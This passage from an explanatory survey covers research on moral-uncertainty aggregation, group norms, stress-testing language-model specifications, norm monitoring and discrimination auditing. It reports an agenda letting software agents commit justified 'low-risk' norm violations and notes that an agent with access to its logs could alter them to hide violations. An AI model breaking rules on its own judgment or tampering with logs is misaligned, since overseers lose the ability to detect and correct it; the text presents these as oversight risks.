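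They propose two replacements. The k-trimmed mean sorts the theories by how they score an action, discards theories from each end up to a total credence of k, and averages the rest. With k = 0.1, the duty-based theory drops out, the rooms score about −1 and −2, and the robot goes left. The weighted median takes the middle score, weighting each theory by its credence, and also sends the robot left. They also prove that a group of theories cannot systematically dominate the trimmed mean if its combined credence is k or less, or the median if its combined credence is less than half.

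Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this protection has a drawback. Under the median, a theory with 51% of the credence decides alone, however low the result scores under the others. They suggest moderate trimming as the likely compromise. Even that would exclude a small minority view that was right about a catastrophe, much as n-BDI discounts a lone expert. Designers who want an absolute ban that only a few people support would have to enforce it outside the calculation. The method also assumes that the scores of different moral theories share one scale, and Szabo and colleagues leave open how to obtain those scores.

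### Norms for a group

Criado has also looked for norms that several people can accept. The privacy system described earlier predicted norms for one person at a time and had no way to set them for a speaker shared by a family. *Multi-user Norm Consensus* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2024) uses optimisation to find the smallest set of norms that covers as much of what all the users want as possible. This suits users whose preferences differ but don't conflict. If one parent wants the speaker to share recordings and the other refuses, no norm about sharing can satisfy both.

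A norm that suits everyone can also go out of date. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) study systems made up of people, organisations and the software agents that act for them. Such a system is in equilibrium when its norms match its members' values. It loses that equilibrium when, for example, a vaccination requirement stays in force after the pandemic ends. The organisation can then revise the norm, or the members can reconsider their values.

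The mismatch is hard to notice in time. Compliance rates are a poor guide, because they do not separate people who agree with a norm from people who fear the penalty. Ajmeri and colleagues want to treat patterns of violation and complaint as evidence about the norm, and even to let agents test its limits through low-risk violations that they justify. Their paper is a research agenda, so nobody yet knows whether this would work. It would make oversight harder in one respect, because someone would have to judge whether each violation was a fault in the agent or a reasonable protest. Letting software agents revise their values is also risky, because a system could reach equilibrium by adapting its agents to a bad norm. Ajmeri and colleagues accept that some disobedience may be desirable, and they would have an agent consult the person it represents when necessary.

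### When written principles collide in a language model

Criado's web manager can detect conflicts by logic because its norms are formulas. The principles that AI companies write for language models are in English, so researchers have to look for conflicts by experiment. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

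This produced more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). In a varied subset of 300,000, at least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially on over 70,000.

The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, using three models from different companies as judges and taking the majority verdict.

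| | Random scenarios | Scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model failed | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Some failures came from conflicts between principles in the document. One principle requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. When a request could serve either research or harm, both answering and refusing can break a principle. But all five models failed in only about one in twenty of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly, and in about one in ten of those where they disagreed most. In the rest, at least one model gave an answer the judges accepted, so situations with no acceptable answer seem to be much rarer than situations in which models disagree.

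The judges' verdicts are uncertain as well, since any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. The judge o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out established science was itself inaccurate.

Where the principles allowed more than one response, models from different companies tended to resolve conflicts differently. Claude models favoured ethical responsibility, Gemini favoured emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke conflict, so the percentages do not measure how often models break their principles in everyday use. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

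### Finding violations that nobody saw

A sanction deters an agent only if somebody notices the violation. The fireman's design assumed that enforcement never fails, and Criado's later work drops that assumption. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) point out that watching everything is often too expensive, which is why traffic authorities put speed cameras in only a few places. They propose a monitor that infers the actions it missed from the changes it can see.

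In an example from Criado and Such, three robots move between six offices, and a norm forbids a robot to enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. Robot 1 starts in office A and robot 3 in office E. In the first step, the cameras record only robot 1 leaving A. In the second, they record robot 3 leaving A. Robot 3 must therefore have moved from E to A during the first step. Robot 1 was in A when that step began, so robot 3 broke the norm. The cameras never record robot 2, so the monitor searches the moves it could have made. If all of them were forbidden, the monitor can infer that robot 2 broke the norm, even if it can't identify which move robot 2 made. They report that reconstructing actions like this significantly increased the number of violations detected.

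A monitor can also choose whom to watch. In *Selective Norm Monitoring* (Criado and Such, 2016), the monitor predicts what each agent could do next. It then ranks the agents by multiplying the share of their possible actions that might be relevant to a norm by the share that certainly would be. Suppose a norm forbids opening a file that someone else has open. One user can only log in, so the monitor need not watch them. A second already has the file open and can only upload, download or close it, so this user scores 0. A third can log out, open that file or open another one. One of these three actions would break the norm, so this user scores 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11 and the monitor watches them. This selection also significantly increased the number of violations found.

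The ranking would be a poor guide to a versatile agent. If one of an agent's 1,000 possible actions is forbidden, the agent scores one in a million, even if that action is the most dangerous one available to any agent in the system. According to the paper, a monitor could weight the score by the importance of the norm or by an agent's record, which would reduce the problem.

*Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems* (Criado, 2018) extends the approach to choosing sensors on a budget. In its smart-home example, users must not change the thermostat, and they must not open the window while the air conditioner is on. A window sensor costs 1, an air-conditioning sensor costs 5, and the budget is 5. The window sensor would record the window opening but could not establish whether the air conditioner was on, so it would soon be unable to prove any violation. The air-conditioning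 sensor would catch every change to the thermostat. In simulations, Criado's algorithm found more violations than other methods that were fast enough to use, and slightly fewer than optimal methods that were too slow.

Criado also proves that the monitor's inferences about the world are correct under the following assumptions. The monitor has complete information about the starting state and the possible actions, including each action's conditions and effects. An action always has the same effects, and only the agents' actions change the world. The monitor's sensors may miss events but never report false ones.

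Almost none of these assumptions hold for a general-purpose AI system with an email account and a command line. Nobody can list everything it might write, and the effect of an email depends on who reads it. Other people and programs edit the same files, so a changed file does not prove that the agent changed it. An agent with access to its own logs might also alter them. These gaps would let violations go undetected. The monitor also identifies a culprit by ruling out every other explanation, so if its list of actions is incomplete, it can flag an agent that did nothing wrong.

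The method fits better where an AI system acts through a narrow interface with a fixed set of operations, such as a payment system. Criado and Such make a similar point about black markets, where the authorities cannot see the illegal sale but can detect the money laundering. Such a monitor could establish that an agent had paid a forbidden account, but not whether it had lied to a manager to get the payment approved, unless someone had first defined lying as an action with known conditions and effects.

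## Fairness in automated decisions

A norm monitor looks for individual forbidden acts. It can miss discrimination, because a bank may have a plausible reason for each loan it refuses and still turn down women far more often than men. An auditor has to compare many decisions to find that pattern. Explicit norms can help even when a learned model with no readable rules makes the decisions, because the auditor applies the norms from outside.

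Discrimination law protects people on the basis of attributes such as sex, race and religion. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when a company refuses to hire foreigners. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. A company that refuses all requests for part-time work without good reason may indirectly discriminate against women, even if it does not intend to.

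### Three prohibitions and their exceptions

Criado, Ferrer and Such (2020), in *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination*, turn these ideas into norms for machine-learning systems. The same researchers published an extended version, *Attesting Digital Discrimination Using Norms* (2021). They want people without statistical training to be able to check whether a system may discriminate. Their norms are simpler than those of n-BDI, with no sanctions or expiry. Each is a prohibition, and a permission can make an exception to it:

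| Norm | What it forbids | Example of a permission |
|---|---|---|
| Input norm (explicit direct discrimination) | Using a protected attribute as an input | A school may consider religion when it hires a religion teacher |
| Proxy norm (implicit direct discrimination) | Using inputs that reveal a protected attribute | A fire service may use fitness tests, although the results correlate with gender |
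| Outcome norm (indirect discrimination) | Giving a group an outcome at less than a set fraction of the highest group's rate | Women who drive for Uber may earn less on average if experience, hours and locations explain it |

If x is the set fraction, a system breaks the outcome norm when

P(outcome | group) < x × the highest P(outcome | any group).

Suppose x is 0.8 and a bank approves 40% of women and 60% of men. The ratio is 40 / 60 = 0.67, so the bank breaks the norm. It would have to approve at least 48% of women to comply.

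The norm covers every outcome, including bad ones, so a small gap can also count as a violation. A bank that approves 90% of women and 96% of men has an approval ratio of 0.94, which is acceptable. But it refuses 10% of women and 4% of men, a ratio of 0.4, which would count as a violation under the test because men receive too few refusals.

Permission to use an attribute as an input also covers other inputs that reveal it, but it does not cover unequal outcomes. An employer allowed to consider gender in order to hire more women would still break the norm against unequal outcomes if men's chances of being hired fell too far below women's.

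### How the test works

The user supplies a dataset of past decisions, lists of the inputs and protected attributes, any permissions, and the value of x. The algorithm then goes through five steps:

1. It generates the norms. Each protected attribute gets one input norm, one proxy norm, and an outcome norm for every combination of group and outcome.
2. It looks for protected attributes among the inputs. If it finds one without a permission, it records a violation and provisionally labels it "inconsequential". It then drops the proxy norm for that attribute, since an input obviously reveals itself.
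3. It tests whether the inputs reveal any remaining protected attribute. If they do and no permission applies, it records another provisionally inconsequential violation.
4. It compares the groups' outcome rates. If a rate is too low and no permission applies, it records a violation of the outcome norm, and any provisional violation for the same attribute becomes consequential.
5. It reports the violations together with the permissions and the value of x.

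A violation is therefore inconsequential if the system uses or reveals a protected attribute but the groups' outcomes remain within the limit. Criado and colleagues still report it as a possible sign of bad practice. Their example is a university that considers applicants' disabilities, though this has little influence on its decisions.

The label "inconsequential" can mislead. Suppose a bank marks every woman down slightly and approves 50% of women and 60% of men. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.83, so the algorithm labels the use of gender inconsequential, even though some women lost a loan because of it. Under UK law, treating an individual less favourably because of a protected characteristic is direct discrimination, as Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) explain in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*. Similar approval rates across groups do not make that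 treatment lawful.

### What the test flagged

Criado and colleagues set x at 0.8, following a US guideline on selecting employees. They treated an input as revealing a protected attribute if their normalised mutual information was at least 0.6, on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (perfect correlation). They also required differences in outcomes to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 2020 paper covers the first two datasets below, and the 2021 paper adds the third.

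| Dataset | Outcome | What the test flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (48,842 records) | Income above or below $50,000 | Too few high incomes among women, black people and Nicaraguans, and too few low incomes among married people |
| German credit (1,000 records) | Good or bad credit risk | Too few good ratings among foreign workers |
| COMPAS | Low, medium or high risk of reoffending | Too few low-risk scores among African Americans |

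In the Adult data, 1,179 of 10,771 women (11%) had high incomes, compared with 6,662 of 21,790 men (31%). The women's rate was 0.36 times the men's. These counts cover only 32,561 of the records.

The researchers report only violations of the outcome norm. They assumed that the protected attributes were not among the inputs, so no system could have broken the input norm.

The Adult and German tests examine outcomes recorded in datasets, not the decisions of a deployed model. The Adult result means that women in the data earned less than men. A model trained on these records might repeat the pattern, but the test did not examine one. The COMPAS dataset, by contrast, contains the actual scores from a commercial tool that judges and parole officers use. But the test compares how often each group receives a score without checking whether the scores were right. An appendix proposes a further norm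 against giving one group correct results much less often than another, but the case studies do not use it.

### Who decides what is excusable

A bank could approve 40% of women and 60% of men for different reasons. Suppose it approves 80% of applicants with high incomes and 20% of those with low incomes, whatever their gender. If a third of the women and two-thirds of the men have high incomes, the approval rates are 40% and 60%. Another bank could produce the same rates by giving women lower scores because of their gender.

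The user has to decide whether the difference in income justifies the gap, which is contested when women's lower pay may itself reflect discrimination. If the user adds a permission, the gap no longer counts as a violation. The researchers permitted unequal outcomes by age in both the Adult and German tests, so neither test could flag age discrimination.

A permission is also imprecise, because it switches off the outcome norm for a group and an outcome however large the gap becomes. A bank with a good reason for approving only 40% of women could approve 5% without a warning. Sargeant and Magnusson describe a more precise measure, conditional statistical parity, which compares people who share the same legitimate features. It would compare women and men with similar incomes, and so distinguish a bank that considers only income from one that marks women down. Somebody would still have to decide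 whether income is a legitimate feature.

Criado and colleagues reply that the report lists the permissions and the value of x, so anyone who disagrees with a permission can remove it and run the test again. Removing permissions is also useful when the law changes. For example, insurers in the EU could set prices by sex until 2012, when a European Court of Justice ruling ended the practice. An auditor would only have to delete one permission to reflect the ruling. But the list helps only if someone outside the organisation sees the report and has the data to repeat the test. It is also unclear whether people without technical training understand the report, since the researchers left user studies for future work.

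### How the norms differ from the law

A report with no contested permissions would still not settle whether a system is lawful. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, examines the gap between EU discrimination law and technical definitions of fairness. *Bias Mitigation Methods*, by Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), draws on research led by Wachter and reports that EU courts have rarely given statistical measures much weight and prefer to look at the circumstances of each case. The 0.8 ratio is an American rule of thumb, and the code of practice for the UK's Equality Act has no equivalent, according to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019).

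The input norm is stricter than UK law in one respect. Sargeant and Magnusson note that the UK has no general ban on considering a protected characteristic, and that including one may make a model more accurate without harming anyone in the group. They also argue that deleting the characteristic does not protect an organisation from a claim of direct discrimination, because another input may correspond to it exactly. UK courts treated the state retirement age as an exact proxy for sex when it differed for men and women. Waller and colleagues partly disagree. They write that removing protected attributes does prevent direct discrimination, though they acknowledge the argument about close proxies.

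The proxy norm, by contrast, covers more than the exact correspondence that UK courts look for. With a threshold of 0.6, a strong but imperfect correlation counts as a form of direct discrimination. A UK court would be more likely to consider it indirect discrimination, which an employer can try to justify.

These differences matter less if people use the test to decide where to investigate. Criado and colleagues reasonably describe what it finds as potential discrimination. A clean report is not enough to prove that an organisation is compliant.

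### Checking a language model that reads CVs

The test assumes a fixed list of inputs, such as job and salary. A language model that screens job applicants reads free text, which makes two of the norms hard to use. An employer can delete the gender field from an application, but a first name, a women's college or a period of maternity leave may still reveal the applicant's gender. If nearly every CV reveals it, nearly every screening system breaks the proxy norm, so the result does not help an auditor tell fair systems from unfair ones.

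The outcome norm works as before, since it requires only each applicant's group and result. Employers already do some monitoring of this sort. *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reports that many employers said they trialled automated hiring tools and monitored them for bias, sometimes with monthly reviews. The obstacle is often missing data. Waller and colleagues point out that organisations may not record protected attributes, because of the cost or because they misunderstand what the law allows.

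An auditor could also change only the name on a CV and see whether the model's answer changes. This resembles counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would get the same result if their protected attribute were different. Changing the name tests whether the model relies on gender, which the input norm cannot do with free text. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models sometimes give different answers to the same query, so a single changed answer would prove little. The auditor would have to run both versions many times and compare how often each answer appears.

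### Repairing one violation can cause another

The test finds possible discrimination but does not correct it. Bias mitigation tries to correct it by changing the data, the training or the outputs until the model meets a chosen fairness measure. Waller and colleagues give an example in which ten men and ten women apply for six interviews. The model picks four men and two women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5. After mitigation it picks three of each, and the ratio is 1.

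One man has lost an interview and one woman has gained one because of their sex. According to Waller and colleagues, changing an outcome on this basis is unlawful in the UK except in special cases of "positive action", while US law has been more permissive in some circumstances. The norms also conflict here if the mitigated model uses sex as an input, because it then breaks the input norm to satisfy the outcome norm. The algorithm would then classify the violation as inconsequential, although the man who lost his interview might have a claim.

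Criado co-authored a paper on this problem, *Investigating the Legality of Bias Mitigation Methods in the United Kingdom* (Jorgensen, Waller and colleagues, 2024). The paper sorts mitigation methods by whether they make a model more or less reliant on protected characteristics, and applies these categories to an immigration case. It warns that a model that relies too heavily on protected characteristics may discriminate directly, even if its developers adopted the mitigation method to make it fairer. The research also forms part of Mackenzie Jorgensen's doctoral thesis, *Mitigating Negative Impacts from Socio-Technical AI* (2025), which Criado co-supervised.

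### When a fairer model leaves people worse off

A lawful correction to an unfair model may still fail the people it is meant to help. *Not So Fair* (Jorgensen, Richert et al., 2023), which Criado also co-authored, simulated a bank that uses models to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. It generated 100,000 applicants from 2003 US credit-score data. Of these, 88% were white and 12% were black, and the study treated the black applicants as the disadvantaged group. The models' only inputs were each applicant's race and credit score.

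A borrower who repaid gained 75 points on their credit score, and one who defaulted lost 150. Applicants the bank refused counted as unaffected. With these values, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if they are more than two-thirds likely to repay. Only 34% of the black applicants in the data would have repaid.

The researchers used one mitigation method, which trains a model to balance accuracy against a fairness constraint. They tried two algorithms for it and used the more effective one for their main results. They compared five constraints:

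| Constraint | What must be equal for both groups | Effect on black applicants, compared with no mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants who get a loan | Worse, with the largest loss |
| Equalised odds | Loan rates among those who would repay, and among those who would default | Worse |
| Equality of opportunity | Loan rate among those who would repay | Worse |
| False positive rate parity | Loan rate among those who would default | Worse |
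| Error rate parity | Share of wrong predictions | About the same |

Black applicants therefore ended up worse off under four of the five constraints. White applicants gained about the same amount from the bank's lending with or without the constraints. The constraints did reduce the disparities they targeted. With a decision tree model, for example, demographic parity cut the gap in loan approval rates from 49 percentage points to less than one, and accuracy fell only from 88% to 85%.

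As a simplified example, suppose the bank lends to 60% of white applicants but only 20 of 100 black applicants, and 17 of those 20 repay. The average change for the black applicants is (17 × 75 − 3 × 150) / 100 = +8.25 points. If the bank equalises the rates by lending to 60 of them, and 30 repay, the average change is (30 × 75 − 30 × 150) / 100 = −22.5 points. The bank now satisfies the outcome norm, because the ratio of the two groups' loan rates has risen from 0.33 to 1, but the black applicants the norm was meant to protect are worse off on average.

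The result depends partly on how much harm a default does. When Jorgensen and colleagues made gains and losses equal, at about 100 points, only demographic parity caused an overall loss, but the same four constraints still did worse than no mitigation. Demographic parity remained worst even when a repaid loan counted twice as much as a default. Training on data with more black applicants, or with more who repaid, did not solve the problem when the researchers tested the models on a realistic population.

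The simulation leaves out many effects of lending decisions. A refusal can leave someone without a home or a business, and a loan can be worth having even if it damages the borrower's credit score. Counting these effects would make mitigation look better. The study is good evidence that fairness constraints can backfire, but it cannot show how often they do in real banks.

Jorgensen's thesis reports better results for disadvantaged groups from cost-sensitive learning, in which developers specify how bad each kind of error is for the model to use in training. This is expected if the specified costs match the harms the researchers then measure. Cost-sensitive learning also leaves the difficult judgement to whoever sets the costs. With the credit-score values above, the bank would lend only to people with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. Applying this rule equally to both groups could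 produce very different approval rates and break the outcome norm.

The lesson for alignment is that a model can satisfy a stated measure without benefiting the people it is meant to protect. Preference learning carries a similar risk because it trains a model towards a score that only stands in for what people want. Writing the measure down as a norm makes it easier to criticise, but an auditor who looks only at approval rates will not see the defaults. Finding them requires data on what happened to people after the decision, and Jorgensen and colleagues note that such data are usually unavailable for applicants whom a bank turns away.
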